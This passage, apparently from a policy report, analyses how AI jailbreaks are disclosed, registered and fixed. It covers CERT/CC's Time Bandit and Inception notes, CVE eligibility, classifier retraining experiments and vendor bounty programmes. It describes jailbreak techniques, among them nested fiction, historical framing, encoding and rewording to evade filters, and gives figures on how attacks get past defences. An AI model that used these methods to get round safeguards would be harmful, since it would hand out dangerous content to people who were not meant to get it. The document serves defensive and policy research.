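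SecurityWeek had the opposite experience with some other GPT-4o jailbreaks, which used encoding to disguise requests and had been disclosed by a researcher through a Mozilla bounty programme. Its journalists could not reproduce them and concluded that OpenAI had patched them. This is also weak evidence, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on another try, and a patch that stops the published wording may miss a close variant. In both cases journalists checked the fix publicly because neither OpenAI nor a coordinator had published a check.

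CERT/CC broke no rule by publishing a jailbreak that still worked, since its policy is to publish after 45 days with or without a patch. The problem is that it revealed more than it does for software, where it describes a flaw but withholds the exploit. For Time Bandit, it described the kind of setting to use, the order in which to proceed, and the historical periods that had worked best in its tests. Because jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, a good description of one is already most of the exploit. Professionals used to need weeks to build a software exploit, but a reader of the note could try the jailbreak immediately. According to figures from the company Pillar Security, cited by SC Media, attacks on language models took an average of 42 seconds and five interactions.

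The note may not have added much danger, because jailbreaks were already a common topic on cybercrime forums, according to SC Media, and heise online observed that such methods were not new. Even so, CERT/CC could have announced the jailbreak and named the vendor but left out the method until someone had shown that the fix worked. Project Zero's early notices for software do roughly this.

### Inception

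The second note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), describes two techniques. Kuszmar reported the first, called Inception, which places one fictional scenario inside another. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which approaches forbidden material through indirect questions. Nearly the same wording worked on several companies' services, which CERT/CC took as a sign that many popular AI systems share a weakness.

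CERT/CC listed eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. It listed the same services, except Meta AI, for the second jailbreak. CERT/CC published on 25 April 2025, but some vendors had had more time to prepare than others.

| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Vendor statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
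| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | No entry | No entry |

X, which the note names as the vendor of Grok, had 17 days, about a third of what the first group had. Microsoft's Copilot is on both lists of affected services, but Microsoft is missing from the vendor table, so readers cannot tell when CERT/CC contacted the company, or whether it did. CERT/CC gave no reason for the late notices. Whatever the reason, a shared jailbreak makes them costly. There can be only one publication date, because an account of how the jailbreak works on one service is also an account of how it works on the others. CERT/CC could either have made everyone wait for X or published before X had had a normal period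 to respond, and it published. (Several later proposals would give developers a common channel for such notices.)

According to the note, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the table contains only one statement, from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's status for Inception is "Not Affected", although CERT/CC's list of affected services includes the company.

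The example of the jailbreak's output that DeepSeek received apparently contained internal parameters and a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, hidden from the user. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up, so no real information had leaked. It therefore called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural-level vulnerability, and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

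So DeepSeek agreed with CERT/CC that users could bypass the model's safeguards, but still counted itself as unaffected. That position is consistent if only leaks and faults in the system's design count as vulnerabilities. The two disagreed about what "vulnerability" means, and the resulting table entry is easy to misread as "the jailbreak does not work here".

The table lists every other company's status as "Unknown". Readers can tell that some vendors changed something, but not which ones, or whether the changes stopped both jailbreaks or only the wording in the reports. Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral had also released open-weight models. If those models shared the weakness, changing the hosted service did not fix copies that people had already downloaded.

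CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought they posed a greater risk because they worked on so many services. The Hacker News (2025) repeated CERT/CC's descriptions of the techniques to a wider audience the following week.

### What the process achieved and what it lacked

CERT/CC's clearest success was reaching companies. It got through to OpenAI after a researcher with a working jailbreak had tried for weeks and failed. Four months later, it had contacted at least seven companies about Inception. Companies seem to pay more attention to a known coordinator than to a stranger, but they gave CERT/CC little explanation in response.

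How much the process changed the services is less clear. OpenAI was deleting some of the prompts, and several companies had apparently altered something before the second note. These companies adjust their safeguards all the time for their own reasons, so it is unknown whether CERT/CC's deadline sped up any of this. Arora and colleagues could estimate the effect of disclosure on software patches because they had many flaws and a patch date for each, whereas here there are three jailbreaks and no fix dates.

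The process also produced a public record. Each note has a number, a date, the finders' names and a description of the problem, so a journalist or a rival developer can tell which jailbreak someone means. Without CERT/CC, Time Bandit might have become public only as a news story.

Neither note gives a version number, which readers of a software advisory use to tell whether they are affected. In the machine-readable copy of the Time Bandit note, CERT/CC left the list of affected products empty and explained that such notes mainly identify vendors. OpenAI could change GPT-4o or the filters around it on any day without changing the model's name, so the name doesn't identify a version. A dated test result would be a workable substitute. For example, a note could report that the jailbreak succeeded in seven of ten attempts on a given day with given settings.

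Neither note reports a test made after the vendors' changes. The machine-readable copy of the Time Bandit note has a release date of July 2026, a year and a half after the original, and it still describes the jailbreak as mitigated based on the same statement. Kuszmar could have tested the fix in an afternoon, and the journalists' tests suggest what he would have found.

Neither note recommends any action to readers. Ordinary ChatGPT users hardly needed advice, since a jailbreak does not attack the person who types it. But a business that had built a product on one of these models could have added its own checks on requests and answers if it had known that the provider's checks could be bypassed. Other AI developers could have tested their own models. According to BleepingComputer, Kuszmar had tried Time Bandit on Google's Gemini and partly succeeded, yet the note on Time Bandit lists OpenAI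 as the only vendor.

### Whether a jailbreak can receive a CVE identifier

CERT/CC can assign CVE identifiers, but it published both notes without one. In the machine-readable record for Inception, it left the list of identifiers and the severity score fields empty.

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, had treated a jailbreak as a software flaw more than a year earlier. Its advisory ZDI-23-1772, *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), describes a way to make ChatGPT produce text about people or things in a picture that its policy should have blocked. OpenAI replied that this type of problem was outside its bug bounty programme and that it would pass the report to the right team. The next day the Zero Day Initiative told OpenAI that it would publish the case as a zero-day, its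 label for a flaw without a patch. The advisory appeared on 13 December 2023. It lists two dates for the original report, 21 November and 5 December, so OpenAI had either 22 or eight days before publication.

The advisory's CVE identifier field is blank, and the only remedy it lists is to restrict use of the application. The Zero Day Initiative gave the flaw a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, using a scoring system that fits jailbreaks awkwardly. The score depends on how badly a flaw harms confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether the system keeps running). The Zero Day Initiative entered high harm to confidentiality and none to the other two, which is arguable for unwanted text about a person in a photograph. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon may harm none of the three, and the formula would then give it zero.

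The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has a similar problem in its first half, which requires a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second half is broader and, like ISO/IEC's definition, depends on whether someone can violate a security policy. A developer's ban on weapons instructions might be a security policy because its purpose is to prevent harm, or it might be a content rule, like a newspaper's ban on swearing.

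Several other provisions in version 4.0 of those rules, which took effect in August 2024 and so predates both CERT/CC notes, bear on the question:

- An authority may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. There is even a special tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services.
- Getting past a detection system normally does not count as a vulnerability, unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. A jailbreak that slips past a classifier looks much like this.
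- If the vendor decides that its product has a vulnerability, other authorities should agree.
- If an authority honestly cannot decide, it should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the problem under one name.

The rules therefore allow a jailbreak to be registered but don't clearly require anyone to register it. The CVE programme set up an AI Working Group in August 2024 to settle such questions. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, heard that the group was drafting a position on identifiers for AI. By the end of April the group had a first draft of a "playbook" ready for review and a proposal to tag AI-related records, according to the Board's minutes. On 1 October the group told the Board that most issues arise in the applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and on flaws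 in how programs load model files. Board members were still discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

In *No CVE, no problem?*, Yonatan Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, gave an outside account of the group's early conclusions. He wrote that a prompt injection that only gets past detection would generally receive no identifier, while one that exposes personal data could. By that standard, most jailbreaks, including Time Bandit and Inception, would not qualify for one.

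In 2026 the CVE Program's public work on AI also took up a different problem, the use of AI to find ordinary software flaws, which was the subject of its July forum. Its pilot for frontier AI researchers likewise concerns the flaws they find and report. Under the pilot's terms, any public disclosure that meets the program's criteria should get an identifier regardless of severity. "Low severity" alone would therefore not rule out a case like Inception, but the criteria would still have to cover it.

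In its November 2025 CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) put jailbreaks out of scope and directed people to separate channels for safety reports. It also said that it would generally not reserve CVE identifiers for problems on its own servers, so Time Bandit would probably have been ineligible for both reasons. As a CVE numbering authority, OpenAI decides first whether to assign identifiers for its products, but its decision may not be final. Under version 4.0 of the CVE rules, when an authority declares in advance that it will not assign identifiers for a publicly disclosed problem, a supervising organisation must independently decide whether a vulnerability exists.

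The chip maker NVIDIA defends the narrow view in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, arguing that a jailbroken model is doing what it was trained to do and that the fault lies with an application that failed to detect or limit hostile prompts. An identifier should help users find and repair a particular defect, and they learn nothing new from one that only records that language models can be jailbroken. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for a model that someone deliberately sabotaged during training, because the bad model is a distinct file that people can track.

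This argument is persuasive for a bare model file but less so for ChatGPT, an application that surrounds the model with filters and a policy. In the Time Bandit case, ChatGPT flagged the prompt as forbidden and deleted it, but answered it anyway. That looks like an ordinary application defect, which engineers might fix by blocking the answer whenever the filter removes the question. It is also not a detection bypass in the usual sense, because the detection worked. Of everything in these cases, this defect had the strongest case for a CVE identifier. NVIDIA's paraphrase of the CVE definition also omits the broader second half, under which a jailbreak is most likely to qualify.

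Keller argues that without some common label, findings scatter across blogs and separate advisories, and security teams struggle to spot duplicates or compare severity. Some AI problems already get CVE identifiers. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and classed roughly 0.52% of them, or about 670, as attacks on AI itself. That category is wider than jailbreaks, so the number of jailbreaks must be smaller.

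Even if everyone agreed to register jailbreaks, counting them would be difficult. Under the 2024 rules, products should get separate identifiers unless they share vulnerable code, so Inception, a single technique, would have needed up to eight. If a reworded Time Bandit worked a week after OpenAI's mitigation, someone would have to decide whether it needed a new identifier, which would require knowing how much of the original the fix had stopped.

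## Tests of how well jailbreaks can be fixed

The provider of a hosted model can respond to a jailbreak report by blocking the reported prompt, retraining a classifier to recognise similar prompts, retraining the model itself, or banning the people who use the jailbreak. These fixes differ in how quickly they work, how many variants they stop and how much legitimate use they block.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and dispute Google's view that such fixes take long-term work. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.) The experiments partly support Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but how strongly depends largely on whether "fix" means stopping one prompt, its close variants, or the technique behind it.

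### Blocking the reported prompt

The fastest fix is to add the prompt, or a distinctive phrase from it, to a list of banned text. A provider can do this as soon as it has confirmed the report. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a simple program can tell without error whether a text contains a banned phrase. The filter also blocks little legitimate use, since few people type a long jailbreak prompt by accident, though it would block a researcher who pastes one into a chat to ask about it.

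A list of banned text stops only the text on it. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published an automated method for producing jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Before publication, they told the organisations hosting the large closed models they had studied about their findings, so they expected the examples printed in the paper to stop working. But they wrote that it was unclear whether or how anyone could deal with the underlying problem.

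Zou and colleagues nominally followed the fix-before-report sequence, but the companies could fix only the printed examples, and the paper made public the method for producing more. They defended publishing in full by arguing that the method was simple and resembled earlier work, and that any dedicated team would find it. They also thought the added harm was small for the time being, because manual jailbreaks were already widespread. Researchers were still adapting the method to break newer defences in 2026.

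Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, measured how much rewording it takes to get around a fix. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online and tested 55 representative ones, asking each of 390 forbidden questions five times with every prompt. On an early version of ChatGPT, 37 of the 55 succeeded more than 80% of the time. On the version released on 6 November 2023, about 39 succeeded less than 10% of the time, so OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard without announcing it.

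The most effective prompts still worked in 47.7% of attempts on the new version. When the researchers changed 1% of the words, success rose to 51.7%. Changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10% to 85.7%. The safeguard was evidently broader than a list of exact strings, or the smallest change would have defeated it, but it did not reach far beyond the known wording. (The forbidden questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which models often answered without any jailbreak, so these rates probably overstate success on dangerous requests.)

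### How long public jailbreaks lasted in 2023

Shen and colleagues also recorded how long people kept sharing these prompts between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted the prompts into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families were small, and people shared them for an average of 42 days. On average, the larger families lasted 208 days and appeared in seven of the 14 forums, chat groups, websites and datasets they searched. Five prompts succeeded in 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for more than 240 days.

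These figures measure how long people shared a prompt, which can circulate after it has stopped working or disappear because people got bored with it. Still, one prompt had been public for 240 days, more than five times CERT/CC's 45-day embargo, and worked almost every time. OpenAI's staff could read it on the same websites as everyone else, so private notice of jailbreaks like this one would have added nothing, and the delay was in fixing them. The figures come from ChatGPT's first year, so they are a poor guide to how fast providers respond now.

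Shen and colleagues privately reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations. By the time they submitted their paper, only the research group LMSYS had acknowledged the report.

Some of the people sharing jailbreaks wanted secrecy too. One family of jailbreak prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord, a chat service with private groups, to Reddit, because users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, where they might be detected. They evidently thought publication would bring a fix. Publication can hurt attackers who already have a jailbreak that the provider doesn't know about.

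### Retraining a classifier from a few examples

A classifier can learn to recognise a type of prompt, so it may catch wording that nobody has reported. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Rapid Response*. They had seen developers announce robust defences that others broke within hours, so they proposed that providers instead watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly to each one.

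The researchers took six known jailbreak strategies, including disguising a request in code and escalating gradually over several messages. For each strategy, they prepared separate sets of attempts, with no harmful request appearing in more than one set. The defence learned from a few examples in a training set. They then tested it on new attempts that used the same strategy and on attempts that used a variant it had not seen, such as a different code.

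A handful of examples is too few to train a classifier well, so the researchers made more. They gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it write others in the same style for different harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each strategy. Some were poor copies. The researchers then used the 5,000 to 6,000 resulting jailbreaks, and an equal number of harmless messages, to retrain Llama Guard 2, a small classifier that checks a message before the main model answers it. They then adjusted its threshold so that the system would refuse about as often as before.

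With one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%, averaged over three models. If a jailbreak and an unseen variant of it had each worked in 50% of attempts, the jailbreak would then work in about 0.2% and the variant in about 3.2%, which is 16 times as often. This gap matters because attackers try variants once the original stops working.

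Most of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed jailbreaks alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both kinds of test. When they also trained it on variants generated in 1,000 tries per strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%.

Peng and colleagues compared this classifier with four other defences. One was a set of automatically written text patterns, a more flexible form of blocking known prompts. It worked well against strategies it had seen but lost much more of its effect on the variants than the classifier did. All five defences made the system refuse harmless messages more often. The increase was smallest for the retrained classifier, but this may overstate its advantage, because its harmless training messages came from the same collection as the test messages.

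The experiment counted examples but did not measure how long a fix would take. A classifier this small probably takes hours to retrain, though a provider would also need time to test it before release. The researchers assumed that the provider could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, and suggested that responsible disclosure and bug bounties would help it learn of them sooner. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic used the same kind of fix in 2026 on a model it had already set to refuse more harmless requests than usual. The classifier it trained blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases.

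Jailbreak classifiers need repeated retraining because jailbreaks keep changing. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on one month of jailbreaks and harmless messages from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also retrained a version every week on its own judgements of the new messages. At a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000, the weekly version missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and the unchanged version missed about 4%. Weekly retraining on human labels did no better.

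So a provider can apparently keep up with gradual changes in jailbreaks with little effort. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or were not trying to get around it, and they expected their method to fail against an entirely new technique. Peng and colleagues chose their unseen variants in advance. Nobody in either experiment studied the updated defence and tried to beat it.

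### Retraining the model

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse the jailbreak, but this is the slowest fix. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a leading model is so expensive that its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Retraining also changes the model for everyone, so the developer has to check that it has not started refusing harmless questions on related subjects or become worse at unrelated work.

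*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known test of the idea that a model trained to refuse is harder to fool than a filter attached to it. The researchers tested Circuit Breakers, a method of training models to resist jailbreaks, against an automated attacker that kept adjusting its prompts to the defence. The attacker succeeded in every case on a standard set of harmful requests.

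### Attackers who adapt

Circuit Breakers was one of 12 published defences tested by Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks, but most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of tests, the participants together beat every defence, while an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time.

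These results count against any claim to have fixed jailbreaks for good, but they are weaker evidence about whether a provider can fix the jailbreaks it learns of. Ten of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop prompt injection. The attackers had a great deal of computing power, and those attacking the filters could see how confident a filter was in each decision, which a provider can keep hidden. Most importantly, nobody updated the defences as the attackers adapted. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited protection because filters stop unsophisticated attempts.

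*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an attack on JBShield, a detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak inside a model as it processes a prompt, and a redesign of the detector. An adapted version of Zou and colleagues' 2023 method beat JBShield in up to 53.4% of attempts, in settings where the reported success rate had been zero. The redesigned detector limited the strongest attacker to a 7% success rate, even though that attacker knew exactly how the detector worked and used 13 times as much computing power.

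Anthropic's classifiers have gone through a longer series of attacks and fixes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. Further testing found two classes of jailbreak that could get past it. The classifiers checked questions and answers separately, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built one that checks each answer together with its question, as they describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

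Testers tried to find jailbreaks that would get each system to answer eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | About 53,000 |
| Questions and answers judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
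| The same, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | About 114,000 |

The redesign roughly doubled the work needed to find a serious jailbreak, though two discoveries are too few to give a precise rate. Four jailbreaks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one got the first redesigned system to answer all eight, and it took 100 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues then built a final version that needed less computing power and refused 0.05% of live traffic, compared with the 0.38% they report for the first generation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. An earlier redesigned version had looked just as strong in its bounty programme, but expert testers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

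Jailbreaks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that disguised the conversation. An attacker who still gets an answer after a fix may therefore get a less useful one, which a count of successful jailbreaks would not show.

Attackers may also target the repair process. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic uses rapid response in its safeguards against the most dangerous misuse. They also show that attackers can corrupt the data such a system learns from.

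An attacker can also switch to a different jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all made by combining simple public techniques. Fixing one jailbreak prevents little misuse if the others are as easy to find. But if they share a few techniques, a classifier trained on some of them may catch many of the rest. A low success rate for one jailbreak after a fix doesn't show whether the fix also blocks the others, so a provider would have to test those too.

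### Banning accounts

A provider can ban an account within minutes of detecting misuse. The ban stops one person, at least until that person opens another account, but other people can still use the same jailbreak. It blocks no legitimate use unless the provider bans the wrong account, in which case a customer loses everything they used the model for. A ban also can't stop people who use a model without logging in, and the Time Bandit jailbreak worked for them.

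The experiments above did not measure how much bans help. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic reviews past conversations for patterns of misuse. Judging by the table, that could work, because testers sent tens of thousands of queries for every serious jailbreak they found. An ordinary customer who did the same would have many requests blocked, and the provider could close the account before they found one.

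Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a website doesn't leave the trail of attempts that someone developing one would. Publishing the method therefore weakens account monitoring even if the provider has retrained its classifier, because readers can start from a prompt that almost works. Announcing only that a jailbreak exists would not save them much searching.

### What the impossibility argument proves

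Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues in a paper that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every prompt. A version of the paper appeared in the journal *IEEE Security and Privacy* in June 2026, and Resilient Cyber took it as mathematical proof that patching will never eliminate jailbreaks.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. His proof uses Gregory Chaitin's later form of the theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs.

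1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one gives a longer one.
2. Pick a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for some forbidden prompts, every program that outputs them is longer than n bits.
3. Suppose a guardrail could prove this for a particular prompt, x. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof the guardrail accepts, and outputs that prompt.
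4. This search program would be short. Most of it stays the same whatever n is, and writing n itself takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits outputs x, although the guardrail has just proved that no program of a million bits or fewer can. That is a contradiction, so the guardrail can never prove such a statement, even though infinitely many of them are true.

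The proof does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statements are about how long a program must be to output a prompt. A guardrail can work without proving them, because it only has to decide whether a prompt is forbidden, and step 3 assumes that a program can do that. For example, a policy that forbids every message containing a certain phrase forbids infinitely many messages, so the proof applies to it, but a simple filter catches them all.

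Amer and colleagues give a firmer basis for a similar conclusion. They consider a model that can output any text of any length, and a guard that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. They prove that such a guard exists only if some algorithm can always decide correctly whether an output is forbidden. No such algorithm exists for some rules, such as a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run. Under such a rule, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard can block every forbidden output only by also blocking infinitely many permitted ones.

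Real models have length limits, and for any fixed limit a perfect guard exists in principle, though it may be impossible to build in practice. Vassilev extends his argument to models with limits. He adds that they accept such long prompts that no organisation could test every possible one, which is true whether or not the proof is sound.

Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it means only that every set of guardrails has some prompt that gets past it, and that prompt can differ from one set to another. When a provider learns of a jailbreak, it can add a rule that stops it, though the new set will then fail on some other prompt. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find such prompts, and he recommends that defenders search for new ones and update their rules to cover them. Software is in much the same position. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it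 will do something harmful, but vendors still patch the flaws people report.

These theorems also don't establish how often a guardrail fails. Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum on the average error. They suggest estimating the harm roughly by multiplying the share of uses that come from attackers, the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer, and the damage each answer does. A fix lowers the second of these. If one use in a million is an attack, a billion uses include 1,000 attacks, and a jailbreak that works half the time yields 500 forbidden answers. If a retrained classifier cuts the success rate to 3.2%, as in the earlier example of an unseen variant, the same attacks yield 32.

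The harm from 32 unsafe answers depends on what they contain, since usable instructions for a weapon matter far more than rude poems. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, and think rapid response works best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers and the provider has time to step in. They warn that rapid response alone may not be enough where a single answer can cause great harm.

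## Company reporting programmes that exclude jailbreaks or keep them confidential

A provider must know about a jailbreak before it can retrain a classifier against it. Most large developers run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, but generally exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI also run private bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and participants must agree to keep their findings confidential.

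### Programmes that exclude jailbreaks

Google launched a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025 that pays nothing for jailbreaks. Google thinks a reward programme is the wrong format for "content-related issues" and asks people to report them from inside the product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The top standard reward is $20,000, and bonuses can bring it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. That top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data.

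Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal form explaining why the content is unlawful in their country. Google does not acknowledge thumbs-down reports, and it warns people who use the form that it may take no action. Neither tool has a place to describe how the jailbreak works. Google asks for the context of the conversation, so its staff could perhaps work out the method, but only if they were looking for it.

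Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The classifier experiments support this for known techniques and close variants. Google is right that the underlying weakness will take a long time to fix, and no developer has removed it yet. But Google could use reports to update its filters in the meantime, so the slow repair is a poor reason not to collect them.

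Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Microsoft had a similar rule online in late 2024, under which it normally paid nothing for prompt attacks whose results only the attacker sees. Checking whether an attack affects anyone else's session makes sense for prompt injection, but it fails for jailbreaks because a weapon endangers people who were not in the conversation. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* had a better test. They excluded harmful answers that were already available online, which would still have allowed reports of the jailbreaks that matter most.

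Meta also excludes jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. One reason Meta has given for excluding AI problems is that researchers can't consistently reproduce them. Models do vary from one attempt to the next, but a company can allow for that by accepting attacks that work only some of the time. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts prompt injections that work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could use the same threshold for jailbreaks, but it excludes them from the public programme and tells researchers to apply to its private ones.

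SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, pays between $250 and $20,000 for ordinary security flaws. For jailbreaks, it gave only an email address, in a security file that expired in June 2026. The company says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it takes every report of a safety problem seriously. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to the email address to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

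Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's written record of a risk could later help someone prove the company was negligent. That incentive is real, but nothing in this case shows that it caused the silence. Having too few people to answer reports would produce the same result. Barton-Cooper could only find out whether xAI had fixed the jailbreak by trying it again.

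Anthropic's general security bounty also excludes jailbreaks. In rules dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a "modelbugbounty" address, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. In July, the company's public summary of its safety practices gave users a different address, "usersafety". Both addresses may work, but someone who finds a dangerous prompt shouldn't have to guess which one to use.

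There is also a public form. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page invites anyone to submit universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats, and Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages still listed it in February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send a jailbreak of this kind. Their complaint holds for chemical weapons, which the form doesn't mention, and for most other developers. (For computer attacks, Anthropic opened a separate programme in 2026 that accepts jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model.)

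### How common the exclusion is

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) of the University of Edinburgh surveyed disclosure policies across the AI industry. They took 264 companies from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy in the standard file where websites post security contacts, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They classified what each policy covered and used archived copies to track changes up to August 2025.

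The study found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for reports, and most of the rest accepted them without paying. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among companies that make their own models, about half mentioned AI problems and only 8% had no channel.

Among policies that named particular kinds of AI flaw, the treatment varied a great deal.

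| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own property, but are much less willing to accept reports of ones that make a model produce harmful text.

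The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreak reports comes from only 11 companies, so the exact figure means little. A company's practice can also differ from its written policy. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had patched a serious prompt injection. Piao and colleagues also had no access to private programmes. Still, the larger developers have not become more open to jailbreak reports since the study. Google's AI bounty and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty both launched later and exclude jailbreaks.

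Eight companies said they excluded AI problems because the problems had no demonstrable effect on security, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Only two said they could not patch the problem. One of those was OpenAI, which argued that model safety issues are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. These counts cover every kind of excluded AI problem, including jailbreaks. Most of the companies were therefore arguing about what counts as a security flaw, much as DeepSeek did when CERT/CC contacted it about Inception. Few claimed that private reporting would be useless because no repair was possible.

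Many products run on a model that another company supplies. If someone jailbreaks a travel site's chatbot, for example, the travel company can add a filter, but only the model's developer can change the model, and the person who found the jailbreak may not know who that is. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies using another developer's model either pass reports on to that developer or say publicly whose model they use.

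### Private bounties for the most dangerous jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI do pay for some jailbreaks. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in fields such as weapons and computer attacks (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 the following May and limited the offer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both programmes tested safeguards Anthropic had not yet released. When the second ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new invitation-only programme covering the just-released Claude Opus 4.

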